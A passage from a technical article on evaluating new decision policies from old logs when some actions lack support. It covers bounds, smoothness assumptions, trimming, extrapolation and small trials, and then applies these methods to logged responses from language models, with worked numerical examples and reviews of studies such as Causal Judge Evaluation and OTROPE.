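The last row is the candidate with a fallback on rare cases. Rules of this kind, which use an action only where it was a real option, go back to van der Laan and Petersen's *Causal Effect Models for Realistic Individualized Treatment Rules*, which illustrated them with the treatment of HIV. Switching fully to such a rule is not the best choice here, because beyond a multiplier of about 6, the losses on unclear cases grow faster than the gains on routine ones.

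When m is above 1, no importance weight can exceed m. With m = 3, the largest weight is 2.5, compared with 10 for the candidate. The standard error of the estimated gain is about 0.007 with 1,000 records, compared with 0.027 for the last row.

Kennedy acknowledges that such effects are more descriptive than prescriptive, since they show how outcomes would change with the intensity of treatment rather than who should receive it. That matters in medicine, where nobody can tell doctors to triple their odds of prescribing a drug, but software that computes its own propensities can triple its odds of choosing an action. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, add that the approach is especially useful for repeated decisions, where missing support is more likely.

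A single multiplier can't treat routine and unclear cases differently. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, let it depend on the context and learn it from the log. In the example, a very large multiplier on routine cases and one near zero on unclear cases approach the best policy's 0.76. With m(x) for the multiplier, z = 1 for a logged automatic action and z = 0 for a referral, the value is

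E[ r · (m(x)z + 1 − z) / (m(x)e(x) + 1 − e(x)) ].

Zhao and colleagues tested this in simulations with 1,000 records under a fairness constraint. Standard learning methods produced the worst policies. Shifted policies learned with a reward model or a doubly robust correction did best, while those learned by weighting alone varied widely. The true propensities were never zero, but they were only around 2% for half of the people, so these results are evidence about thin coverage rather than missing support. Some support was missing in a second test, which used hospital records of diabetes patients, and the shifted policies again did better. The outcomes in that test had to be simulated because outcomes under the competing policies couldn't be determined from the real records. The method so far covers two actions and a single decision.

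### The costs of staying within the support

All the fallback and shifting rules need the old policy in production. Sachdeva and colleagues note that after several rounds of logging and retraining, the system might have to evaluate a whole sequence of earlier policies for every request. If the old policy was a group of people, the operator has to keep them on. In the experiments in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019), a copy estimated from the log replaced an unknown old policy with little loss. But a copy, like any estimated propensities, may give a small probability to actions that the old policy never took. Limiting D during training removes the need to keep the old policy in production, since the finished policy runs alone.

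Good actions that nobody tried also stay excluded. If acting on rare cases succeeded 90% of the time, overall success would be two percentage points lower for as long as the fallback remained in place. The problem is worse for actions introduced after the log was made, such as a new article or video. Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, note that such actions have no support in any context, so standard learning methods can't select them however good they are.

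A limited release can reduce support in the next log. Once the system always acts on routine and unclear cases, the new log has no referrals of those cases, so it can't support an evaluation of a later proposal to refer the unclear ones. A shifted policy with a moderate multiplier avoids this because it keeps taking both actions.

The boundary is based on past contexts, and future cases may differ. If more of them are rare, the fallback handles them and the release does no worse there than the old policy. But a change in the mix of covered cases can do harm. With 60% of cases routine, the wider release loses its advantage if unclear cases rise from 30% to more than a third of the total. The narrower release withstands that change, but it depends on the label "routine" keeping its meaning. Suppose the software gives that label to a new kind of case on which acting succeeds only one time in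 ten. Once such cases make up more than a seventh of those labelled routine, acting on the label is worse than referral. The old log contains no cases of this kind, so the operator has to monitor success rates after release.

### Small trials where support is missing

The direct way to extend the support is to try the missing action on a small random share of cases. If the old policy acted on a random 10% of rare cases, 1,000 new cases would include about ten such trials. Three or fewer successes in ten would occur only about 1% of the time if acting succeeded as often as referral (70%), but 99% of the time at the true rate of 10%. Ten trials would almost certainly show whether to act on rare cases, and would lead to about six more failures than referral. Smaller differences need more data. If acting succeeded 60% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 70% would require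 about 170 trials.

Tran-The and colleagues automate this split between logged data and live trials. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible rewards for each action and picks the action whose range has the highest top. If the log has plenty of data on that action, the algorithm uses the logged estimate. Otherwise it takes the action live and updates the range. A second version also skips live trials in logged contexts where the reweighted logged reward is at least as high as the top of the chosen action's range. In one simulation, there were 20 actions, and the old policy skipped a random fifth of them in each context. When 12 actions counted as well recorded, the second version needed about 20% as many live trials as a method that used no log.

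The saving depends on what counts as well recorded. Tran-The and colleagues judge this action by action, and assume that each action's reward is a linear function of the context. In the running example, the algorithm would therefore never try acting on a rare case unless the operator counted each type of case separately. The algorithm also doesn't recheck the logged estimates, so any errors in them persist. *Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, a 2025 paper on combining logs with live learning, notes that most such methods assume the log matches the live environment.

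How much to explore depends partly on how long the system will run. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) gives an algorithm that relies on the log in early rounds and explores more when the horizon is long, because it then has more time to use what it learns. Six extra failures matter little for a system that will handle a million similar cases, if each failure only delays a refund. If a failure could injure someone, the operator may have to forgo the trial and leave the rare cases with the old policy.

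## What can be said about actions the logs never show?

An operator who can neither limit the release nor run a trial still has to decide about the candidate. The log can bound the candidate's value even though some outcomes are missing. Let S be the expected reward from the candidate's supported actions and D, as before, its unsupported share. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the candidate's value is between S and S + D. Khan and colleagues note that this is a version of the worst-case bounds that the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1990.

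In the running example, this is the same range, 0.66 to 0.76, that the method of Bottou and colleagues approaches as the log grows. The candidate's lead over the old policy could be anywhere from −0.067 to +0.033, so we can't tell from the log which policy is better, although trimming and overlap weighting both seemed to support releasing the candidate.

The candidate is better only if acting succeeds in more than (0.727 − 0.66)/0.1 = 67% of rare cases. This break-even rate is often more useful than the interval, because someone who has handled rare cases for years may not know the true rate but still be sure it is well below two-thirds.

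It is better to bound the difference between two policies directly than to compare their separate ranges, because unknown rewards cancel where both policies take the same action. Suppose a rival candidate acts on routine and rare cases but refers unclear ones. Its value lies between 0.69 and 0.79, which overlaps the range for the always-acting candidate, so the ranges alone don't show which is better. But both policies act on every rare case, so the unknown rewards there affect them equally, and the rival is better by exactly 0.03.

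### Bounds from nearby contexts

Worst-case bounds allow acting to succeed on every rare case or on none, whatever happened in other cases. Khan and colleagues tighten them by assuming that the mean reward of an action changes gradually from one context to another. For some measure of distance d and some constant L,

|μ(a,x) − μ(a,x′)| ≤ L·d(x,x′) for all contexts x and x′.

Every context x′ where the old policy sometimes took action a then limits the mean reward in a context x where it never did. The tightest limits are

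lower(a,x) = max over covered x′ of [ μ̂(a,x′) − L·d(x,x′) ],

upper(a,x) = min over covered x′ of [ μ̂(a,x′) + L·d(x,x′) ],

where μ̂ is a reward model that has to be accurate only where the log has data. Averaging the lower limits over the candidate's unsupported decisions, and adding S, gives a lower bound on its value. The upper limits give an upper bound in the same way.

These formulas can ignore the limits that the assumption places between pairs of uncovered contexts. A limit that reaches an uncovered context through another uncovered one is never tighter than the direct limit from a covered context, because, by the triangle inequality, the indirect route is never shorter. The calculation therefore needs only the distances between pairs of records, which takes about n² operations, whereas a general solver for the same problem could need about n⁵.

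In the running example, suppose the system scores each case for how unusual it is, with routine cases at 0, unclear cases at 1 and rare cases at 2. Acting succeeds on 80% of routine cases and 60% of unclear ones, so L must be at least 0.2.

| L | Success when acting on rare cases | Candidate's value | Lead over old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.70 to 0.74 | −0.027 to +0.013 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.69 to 0.75 | −0.037 to +0.023 |
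| 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.67 to 0.76 | −0.057 to +0.033 |
| 0.6 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.66 to 0.76 | −0.067 to +0.033 |

Every value of L that fits the log leaves the comparison undecided. The smallest such value also gives a wrong interval, because the true success rate on rare cases is 0.1. The rate falls by 0.2 between scores 0 and 1 and by 0.5 between scores 1 and 2, but the log covers only the first drop.

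### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,299 records from a public dataset about yeast. The action is to choose one of four classes for a record, and the reward is 1 if the choice is right. The candidate policy chose classes at random according to the probabilities from a logistic regression. The old policy used the same probabilities but set any below 0.05 to zero. The table shows how often the true value lay inside the interval, or within 0.01 of it, over 10,000 repetitions.

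| L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit (worst-case bounds) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

No interval exists at L = 1 or L = 2 because the reward model, fitted only to covered records, already changes faster than L allows. The evaluator at least learns from this that the assumption is wrong. An L of 5 is a weak assumption here, since it lets the mean reward go from 0 to 1 when one of the eight variables changes by a fifth of its range.

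Even the worst-case bounds, which hold by construction in this test, failed to contain the true value in a quarter of the samples of 1,000. The intervals don't account for sampling error in S. Methods for doing this already exist for worst-case bounds, but Khan and colleagues leave the equivalent for smoothness bounds to future work.

The other test used one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when Yahoo chose the featured article at random. Khan and colleagues thinned the log to imitate a policy that showed users with a low score on one feature only the more promising half of the articles. They then evaluated candidates that showed all the articles to more of those users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits lacked support, depending on the candidate. With L = 1, the intervals were 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds for the candidate closest to the old policy and 73.5% narrower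 for the furthest.

Part of this gain comes from the choice of outcome. Few visits led to a click, so it is easy to improve on a bound that allows for a click on every unsupported page. Used alone, the reward model overestimated the candidates' values. Its error grew as the candidates differed more from the old policy, and the intervals widened too.

### Choosing L and the distance

We can tell from the log that L is too small, but never that it is large enough. Khan and colleagues recommend varying L and reporting how the interval changes. They also stress that the assumption depends on the choice of variables and distance, which has to be based on knowledge of the subject.

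In the running example, that choice matters as much as L does. If the same rare cases had a score of 4 instead of 2, an L of 0.2 would give the worst-case bounds.

The method converges slowly when there are many variables. With k variables, the mean squared error of the estimated bounds shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(k+2)), and Khan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a much better rate. Halving the typical error takes 2^(k+2) times as much data, which is 8 times for one variable and 1,024 times for eight.

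Monotonicity, which Khan and colleagues mention, is a cruder assumption than smoothness but sometimes supports a stronger conclusion. It requires that the mean reward only rise or only fall as a context variable increases. If acting succeeds no more often on rare cases than on unclear ones, the candidate's value is at most 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.72, and its lead is between −0.067 and −0.007. The evaluator can then conclude that the old policy is better, which no smoothness assumption could show, although distinguishing a deficit of 0.007 from zero requires about 100,000 records. Monotonicity is also easier to discuss with the designers than a value of L, since they presumably kept the system away from rare cases because they expected it to do badly there.

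### Bounding the error from trimming

Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, use smoothness to check a trimmed result. They split the average effect into a part from the cases that trimming keeps and a part from those it drops. For the kept cases, they use an ordinary doubly robust confidence interval. For the dropped cases, they find the weighted combination of logged outcomes that gives the shortest confidence interval, allowing for the worst reward function that the smoothness bound L permits. Adding the two intervals, each at the 97.5% level, gives a 95% interval for the average effect across all cases.

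Unlike the bounds of Khan and colleagues, this interval includes sampling error and doesn't rely on a fitted reward model. But it assumes normally distributed noise, with a variance the analyst must estimate. It also treats low propensities the same way as zero ones, since the analyst chooses where trimming starts.

To find a plausible L, Ma and colleagues fit a reward model to the kept cases and measure how steeply it changes between pairs of them. They set L at a high percentile of these slopes, such as the 80th or 95th, then calculate how irregular the rewards would have to be to overturn the trimmed finding. In the running example, the trimmed lead of 0.003 can be overturned even at L = 0.2, the smallest value consistent with the log, because the lead across all cases could then be −0.027.

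Ma and colleagues tested the method on 539 people from a Pennsylvania experiment of 1988–89 that offered unemployed workers a bonus for finding a job. The bonus reduced the logarithm of unemployment duration by 0.2 on average. They resampled the data so that people with the highest and lowest estimated effects had propensities as low as 0.005. As this group grew, the trimmed intervals included the true overall effect less often.

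With L at the 95th percentile, the interval for the dropped cases contained their true effect in all 100 repetitions, more often than a 95% interval needs to, so the method is conservative. The test was designed to be unfavorable to trimming, because the cases the logs covered poorly also had unusual effects. It did not include propensities of exactly zero.

The length of the interval for the dropped cases doesn't depend on any outcome, so an operator can use it to plan a trial. Ma and colleagues simulated 500 cases along a line, with poor coverage in the middle and at both ends, and a budget for extra sampling in either the middle or the ends. Judged by propensities alone, the middle was the slightly better choice. Judged by the interval calculation, the ends were much better. At one plausible L, the remaining uncertainty was 0.02 after sampling the ends and 0.10 after sampling the middle.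 The trimmed estimator's interval contained the true effect 90% of the time when the new data came from the ends, and 5% of the time when they came from the middle. A gap in the middle is much easier to estimate because it has covered cases on both sides.

### Extrapolation from a model

A reward model replaces the range with a single prediction. In the running example, a straight line through the success rates of 0.8 and 0.6 predicts 0.4 for rare cases. This gives the candidate an estimated value of 0.70 and a lead of −0.027, which has the right sign but is less than half the true size. The model assumes that the pattern in covered cases continues beyond them. Extrapolating this way can work well, but in tests by Sachdeva and colleagues it worked much less well when the model lacked some of the relevant features.

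Orihara, Komukai and Li (2026), in *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap*, extrapolate across populations instead of contexts. They weight cases by [e(x)(1 − e(x))]^β, which gives overlap weights when β = 1 and the original population when β = 0. Estimates are stable when β is large, so they compute several at large values of β, fit a polynomial to them, and use its value at β = 0 as the estimate for the original population.

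In Orihara and colleagues' simulations with thin coverage, this method estimated the whole-population effect with less bias than trimming or overlap weighting, and with less variance than inverse propensity weighting. Its reported standard errors were also more accurate, at about 90% of the true variability with 2,000 records, compared with 58% for inverse propensity weighting. The polynomial is an approximation, and they recommend varying its degree to see how much the estimate changes.

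The method requires every propensity to be strictly between 0 and 1. The running example violates this requirement because rare cases have a propensity of zero, so their weight is zero for every positive β. The weighted effect of acting falls from +0.069 at β = 1 to +0.054 at β = 0.5, and it approaches the trimmed answer of +0.033 as β shrinks towards zero. The true average effect, which includes the rare cases, is −0.03.

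### Deterministic rules and their boundaries

A log from a deterministic rule has no random choices, but it may contain similar cases that the rule treated differently. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) builds an estimator from such cases. For each case, the method averages the old policy's probability of an action over a small neighbourhood of the context. This average is 0 or 1 except near a boundary where the rule switches actions. There it lies in between, and the evaluator can compare cases on either side of the boundary, adjusting for the average.

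This gives an estimate β_a of how much better action a is than some baseline action. The candidate's value then follows from

V(π) = V(π₀) + E[ Σₐ β_a (π(a|x) − π₀(a|x)) ].

The formula assumes that the difference between two actions is the same in every context. Without that assumption, β_a describes only cases at the boundary, and the method can evaluate only a small shift in it. If the old policy in the running example referred every case above some score, we could learn from cases just below the cut-off how acting works on slightly unusual cases, but not on the most unusual ones.

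In simulations with 50,000 records, five actions and 100 context variables, Narita and colleagues kept the differences between actions constant, as the method requires. With a purely deterministic old policy, the method's typical error was about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a direct method that used a misspecified linear model. When 1% of cases had random actions, adding the boundary cases to the random ones reduced the error only slightly, from about 0.118 to 0.113.

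They also applied the method to the online marketplace Mercari, which sent a coupon to the 80% of new customers with the highest predicted response. In a simple comparison, the coupon appeared to reduce spending by 17% of the average. Among customers near the cut-off, it appeared to raise spending by between 35% and 92%, depending on how wide a range around the cut-off they used. The estimates probably differ because Mercari had been sending coupons to people who otherwise bought little.

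Expanding the campaign pays if each extra dollar of coupon cost brings in more than $10 of purchases, and estimates of that return ranged from $80 to $134. The estimate from the narrowest neighbourhood had a standard error of $130, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the widest neighbourhood gave $92 with a standard error of $28. As Narita and colleagues acknowledge, if the coupon's effect varies between customers, these estimates support only a slight lowering of the cut-off.

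### Earlier contexts and other places

Actions that the old policy never took in the current context may have been possible given what the system knew earlier. A patient whose blood pressure is normal now never gets a certain drug, for example, but patients who looked the same an hour ago sometimes did. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, replaces the usual importance weight with

w(x₀,a) = E[ π(a|x) | x₀ ] / E[ π₀(a|x) | x₀ ],

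where x₀ is the earlier context, and uses this weight in a doubly robust estimator. Support is then necessary only at the level of x₀. In exchange, the reward model's error must not vary with the current context once the earlier context and the action are fixed.

Suppose the earlier context in the running example reveals nothing about the type of case. Every automatic action then has a weight of 1/0.33, or about 3. If the reward model underestimates the reward for acting by 0.1 on every type of case, the ordinary doubly robust estimate tends to 0.66, because it can't correct the error on rare cases. Tamano's estimate tends to the true 0.67. But if the model is right about routine and unclear cases but wrongly predicts 0.6 for rare ones, both estimates tend to 0.72. Tamano's method can correct an error on rare cases only if the same error occurs in cases the log covers.

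Tamano's simulations mostly met this condition. They varied the share of current contexts that were deterministic, up to nearly all of them, while the earlier contexts kept full support. The error of Tamano's method stayed near zero over most of that range, as other methods deteriorated. Another test used 16,043 intensive-care stays to evaluate a rule for giving drugs that raise blood pressure. All four estimators put the rule's success rate at 0.953 or 0.954, but this test was less informative because nearly every patient reached the target pressure anyway and the rule's true success rate is unknown.

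Another hospital or country may have tried an action that the local logs never show. Natsubori and colleagues pool logs from several such domains, grouping those with similar average rewards. Their importance weights use the group's average logging policy, so an action needs support somewhere in the group but not necessarily in the target domain. A reward model accounts for the differences between domains, and the estimate is unbiased if the model gets those differences right, even if its absolute predictions are wrong. Natsubori and colleagues don't expect this condition to hold exactly in practice.

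A test of the method used data from a video app on how much 1,411 users watched of each of 30 videos, with ten artificial domains drawn from these users. The method's error stayed low even when 80% of the videos were new to the home domain. With only about one home record per video, the best competing method had a mean squared error almost seven times as large. However, the domains differed only in their mix of users and their old policies. A given user's average response to a given video was the same in every domain, so the test left out the hardest part of borrowing data: people may respond differently, or procedures may work differently, elsewhere.

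Data borrowed from another office can still be persuasive when the success rate there is far from the break-even rate. If another office had acted on rare cases and succeeded 10% of the time, the two offices would have to be very different for the original office's success rate to exceed the break-even rate of 67%.

### Outcomes predicted by language models

Experts can also estimate what would have happened under an action nobody took, but their time is expensive. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) asked language models for these estimates instead. They used American hospital records of patients given potassium or concentrated salt solution by drip. They gave the model a description of the patient and a quotation from a medical reference work, then asked what blood level a different dose would have produced. A fixed formula converted the answer into a reward, which was 1 inside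 the normal range and lower outside it. They then fitted a linear reward model to the real and predicted outcomes together.

They first checked the predictions against doses patients had actually received. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 scored between 0.79 and 0.89 for potassium and between 0.74 and 0.81 for sodium, on a scale where 1 means every prediction fell in the right category. They then treated one group of patients as the log and another as the candidate's patients, and used the second group's average reward as the true value.

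The predictions helped most where coverage was worst. They cut the error of the direct method by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium when the log contained low-dose patients and the candidate policy gave high doses. When the groups were women and men, who received almost the same doses, the error was already near zero and some models' predictions did not improve it.

These gains are large, but the task was favourable because the body's response to potassium is well understood and the reward depended on a single blood test. The accuracy check also covered only doses that doctors had chosen. A language model could be accurate on those doses but inaccurate on doses that doctors avoided for a particular patient. The same risk arises when a judge model scores new text.

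The error levelled off after about 700 predictions for potassium and 500 for sodium, and averaging the predictions of two models did no better than using the best one alone. Mandyam and colleagues suggest stopping when the doses in the combined data are spread almost evenly, which they measure by entropy. That is a reasonable way to save money, but entropy measures only coverage and would be just as high if every prediction were wrong.

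## Do these remedies work on logs of a language model?

So far the system has chosen from a short list of actions, or at most from a catalogue. When a language model writes free text, every possible response is a separate action, and a revision of the model can change all their probabilities at once. The model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), so the probability of a response with tokens a₁, …, a_T is a product:

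π(a|x) = π(a₁|x) · π(a₂|x, a₁) · … · π(a_T|x, a₁, …, a_{T−1}).

The importance weight of a logged response is therefore also a product of one ratio per token. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that small differences per token accumulate, so the weights on long agent transcripts can span several orders of magnitude.

### How quickly the weights spread out

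The average squared weight is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence introduced with overlap weights. With full support, n records have an effective sample size of about n/(1 + χ²). If the tokens are independent, 1 + χ² for a whole response is the product of the values for its tokens.

Suppose that at every token the old model gives each of two continuations a probability of 0.5, and the new model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Then 1 + χ² per token is 0.55²/0.5 + 0.45²/0.5 = 1.01. If the new model's probabilities are roughly 0.61 and 0.39, it is 1.05.

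| Length of response | 1.01 per token | 1.05 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 tokens | 2.7 | 132 |
| 500 tokens | 145 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |

At 145, a thousand logged responses have an effective sample size of about seven. At 4 × 10¹⁰, no log has enough responses. Real tokens are not independent, but multiplying the per-token factors still works if the factor is the same after every possible beginning of the response. In practice the factor varies, because two models usually assign similar probabilities to the tokens that finish a word and differ more on those that open a sentence. The number of tokens at which the models differ substantially therefore matters more than the length of the response.

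Sampling usually gives every token some probability, so the old model formally has full support. True gaps arise only if the system always picks the likeliest token or discards unlikely ones before sampling. But full support helps little here, because with a factor of 1.05 and 500 tokens, a typical logged response has a weight of about three millionths. The weights average 1 in theory, but nearly all of that average comes from responses that no realistic log contains. In an actual log the average would be close to 0, and the earlier check for missing support would estimate the unsupported share at nearly 100%.

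The doubly robust estimator's failure is harder to notice. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE* that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the estimator's correction term nearly vanishes and the reward model's error stays in the estimate.

### No well-covered prompts to fall back on

Trimming and overlap weighting helped in the running example because the log covered routine cases well. With generated text, there may be no well-covered group of prompts. Suppose a revision changes every answer equally and all answers are equally long, so that χ² is the same for every prompt. A fixed cut-off would drop every prompt. A variance-minimising cut-off would keep them all, since none has an above-average χ². Overlap weights, which fall as χ² rises, would be equal for every prompt and change nothing.

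If answers differ in length, overlap weights are larger for prompts with short answers. Suppose half of all prompts get 20-token answers and half get 500-token answers, with a factor of 1.01 per token. The weights are then proportional to 1/1.2 and 1/145, so prompts with short answers make up 99% of the weighted population. The estimate would be fairly precise but would hardly cover the long answers.

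Another way to keep the weights from becoming extreme is to use each token's ratio separately instead of multiplying the ratios together. Han and Hu show that this also changes what is estimated. Token weights correct the choice of the next token but not the text before it, which still comes from the old model, so they estimate a linear approximation around the old model. Suppose a response succeeds only if both of its tokens are right, and the new model raises the chance of each from 0.5 to 0.8. The success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.64, but the linear approximation gives 0.25 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, because it counts each improvement as if the other token still came from the old model. The approximation may be good enough for training, which changes the model in small steps, but a new release can differ greatly from the old model.

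Overlap can become very poor even when the weights are not long products. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses stored responses, weighted according to their rank, to evaluate a policy that generates N responses and returns the highest-scoring one. On a set of school mathematics problems, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256, because the best of 256 responses is nearly always one that a single draw would rarely produce.

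### Recomputed probabilities

Importance weights also need accurate probabilities, which are harder to get for text than for a two-way choice. The candidate model did not generate the logged responses, so the evaluator has to run each one through it and record the probability of every token, a procedure called teacher forcing. If the operator did not store the old model's probabilities, the evaluator has to do the same with that model.

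Whether these remedies work depends on the software that runs the model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the software that generates responses with the software used for training. The two gave the same token different probabilities, even though both loaded the same parameters. For an ordinary dense model, the differences were consistent with rounding. They were much larger for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a rounding difference can switch a token to different sub-networks. In one such model, a small number of large disagreements raised the average squared ratio between the two probabilities to more than 20. Identical probabilities would give a ratio of 1.

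Storing token probabilities during sampling removes the error from the weight's denominator, but the numerator has the same problem. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that training went wrong even with stored probabilities, because the model that the training software scored differed slightly from the one that generated the text. An evaluator should therefore score the candidate with the software that will serve it to users.

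### Five policies on the same prompts

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested weighting on real generated text. They took 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and collected answers to each from five policies. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. They kept the 4,961 prompts for which they could get every token probability.

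GPT-5 and a judge about sixteen times cheaper, GPT-4.1 nano, each scored every response. Landesberg and Narayan treated GPT-5's scores as the truth and calibrated the cheaper judge by fitting a curve from its scores to GPT-5's on a sample of the old policy's responses. The table shows how well the log covered each of the other four policies.

| Candidate | Effective sample size, raw | After stabilising | Coverage | Inflation of standard error |
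|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9× |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 61× |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 24× |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 38× |

With the raw weights, self-normalised IPS ordered only 38% of policy pairs correctly, worse than guessing. Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised the weights by replacing them with a blend of step functions that only rise or only fall with the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size above 80%, but still only 47% of pairs were ordered correctly. Generating fresh responses from each policy and scoring them with the calibrated judge ordered 94% correctly. (Both figures are averages over many log sizes and shares of labelled responses.) A doubly robust combination of fresh responses and the weighted log also reached 94%,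 so adding the log did not improve the ordering.

The high effective sample size helps explain why stabilising failed. At 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22 around their mean of 1, so the estimate for any candidate differs from the old policy's average score by at most 0.22 standard deviations of the score. All the policies except the unhelpful one scored around 0.75, so an estimator that returned the old policy's average for each of them would have small errors but still rank them at random. The stabilised weights had a typical error of 0.025 on these policies, almost the same as the method with fresh responses.

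### The coverage measure and its bound

To explain the failure, Landesberg and Narayan measure coverage, the share of logged responses that look typical of the candidate. For each response, they compute the average surprisal under the candidate, which is the mean negative log probability per token. A logged response counts as typical if its average surprisal is below the 90th percentile for the candidate's own responses.

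Call the set of typical responses 𝒯, with probability α under the candidate and β under the old policy. By construction α is 0.9, and β is the coverage. The bound comes from the variance of a weighted reward, which is at least the average of w² times the noise in the reward. Inside 𝒯, the squared weights contribute (α²/β)(1 + χ²), where χ² now measures how differently the two policies spread their probability within 𝒯. If σ is the smallest noise in the reward there, the standard error of IPS is at least

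(σα / √(βn)) · √(1 + χ²).

Low coverage raises this floor, but most of the 24-fold to 61-fold inflation in the benchmark must come from the χ² term, since α/√β is only 2.1 at 19% coverage and 1.3 at 49%. Of the three candidates that really differed from the old policy, the one with a different system prompt had both the best coverage and the largest inflation. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on the log when coverage is below 70%. That threshold is a sensible warning sign, but the weights may be unusable even when coverage is higher.

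The measure can also overstate coverage. A bland response with low surprisal counts as typical even if the candidate would almost never write it. Because a single surprisal level applies to all prompts, good coverage on common requests can hide a lack of coverage on rare ones, as counting automatic actions over all cases did in the running example.

Landesberg and Narayan blame both poor overlap and unreliable recomputed probabilities, and accept that they can't fully separate the two. The copy with a new seed shows that the probabilities were unreliable. Its true weights are all exactly 1, so its effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%.

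A simulation with exact probabilities isolates the overlap problem. For medium and large revisions, coverage fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400, and the typical error of IPS grew from about 0.02 to 0.5. Scoring fresh responses gave an error of about 0.01 at every length. The reward depended only on the first token, so a weight for that token alone would have been enough, and all the extra variance came from the other tokens.

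If overlap is poor, their default rules suggest using overlap weights or restricting the evaluation to a subgroup. Neither was among the 13 estimators in the benchmark, and the arithmetic above gives little reason to expect either to help much on long answers.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The 94% figure measures agreement with GPT-5. The documentation of Landesberg and Narayan's software, *CJE*, calls the benchmark a model-reference study and "not human validation". GPT-5 and the cheap judge come from the same company, and if they share biases that people don't, the figure overstates agreement with human judgments. Four of the ten policy pairs include the deliberately unhelpful policy, which should be easy to rank last. A method that ranked it last and guessed the other six pairs would get 70% right on average.

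Calibration can also fail for a new policy. With the curve fitted to the old policy's responses, the unhelpful policy's estimated score was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. This didn't change its rank, but any statement about its quality based on that score would have been badly wrong. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking the calibration against 50 to 200 reference scores for each candidate policy.

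None of this shows that the weights work, since they did no better than chance when tested against the same reference scores. The current version of the software does not reweight logged responses, and that feature is available only in an older, frozen release.

### Matching responses by meaning

Two models can word the same answer differently, and importance weights treat the two wordings as unrelated actions. OTROPE instead compares responses by meaning. It requires human-rated responses from the old model and unrated responses from the new one, but no token probabilities, so it suits commercial models whose operators don't release those probabilities.

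The method has four steps:

1. One or more judge models predict a rating ĝ for every response, old and new.
2. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
3. The method chooses non-negative weights wᵢ on the old responses, summing to 1, so that the weighted old responses lie as close as possible to the new ones. The measure of closeness is optimal transport, the least total distance over which one would have to move the weight of one set to turn it into the other.
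4. It corrects the judges' average rating of the new responses with their weighted errors on the old ones:

V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(new response j) + Σᵢ wᵢ [gᵢ − ĝ(old response i)],

where gᵢ is the human rating of old response i. The third step is simpler than it sounds. Since the weights are free, the cheapest plan sends each new response to its nearest old one, and wᵢ is the share of new responses for which old response i is the nearest. Each new response thus borrows the judges' error on its closest rated neighbour. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the solution, which spreads each match over several neighbours.

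The test used human preferences between pairs of responses. A model's value was the share of comparisons it won against a pool of opponents. Small models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, acted as judges and voted on each comparison. The table shows the average error in the estimated win rate.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge alone (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |
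| Small judges, errors weighted equally | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.122 |
| Small judges, doubly robust | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.125 |
| OTROPE | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.088 |

The gains for the two GPT models are large. The result for Claude comes from a different dataset and is much less certain, because the error had a standard deviation of 0.083 over ten repetitions. The doubly robust estimator used for comparison was also weaker than it might have been, because Xiang and colleagues lacked token probabilities and had to approximate its weights with a classifier that distinguished old responses from new ones. The test therefore doesn't show how OTROPE compares with exact importance weights.

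OTROPE replaces overlap in wording with overlap in meaning. It still assumes that for every kind of response the new model gives, the old model gave something similar. It also assumes that the judges' error changes by at most some constant L per unit of distance between texts. Sampling error aside, the correction is then wrong by at most L times the average distance between new responses and their matches. Khan and colleagues used the same smoothness assumption to bound unlogged rewards, but OTROPE returns a single number rather than a range.

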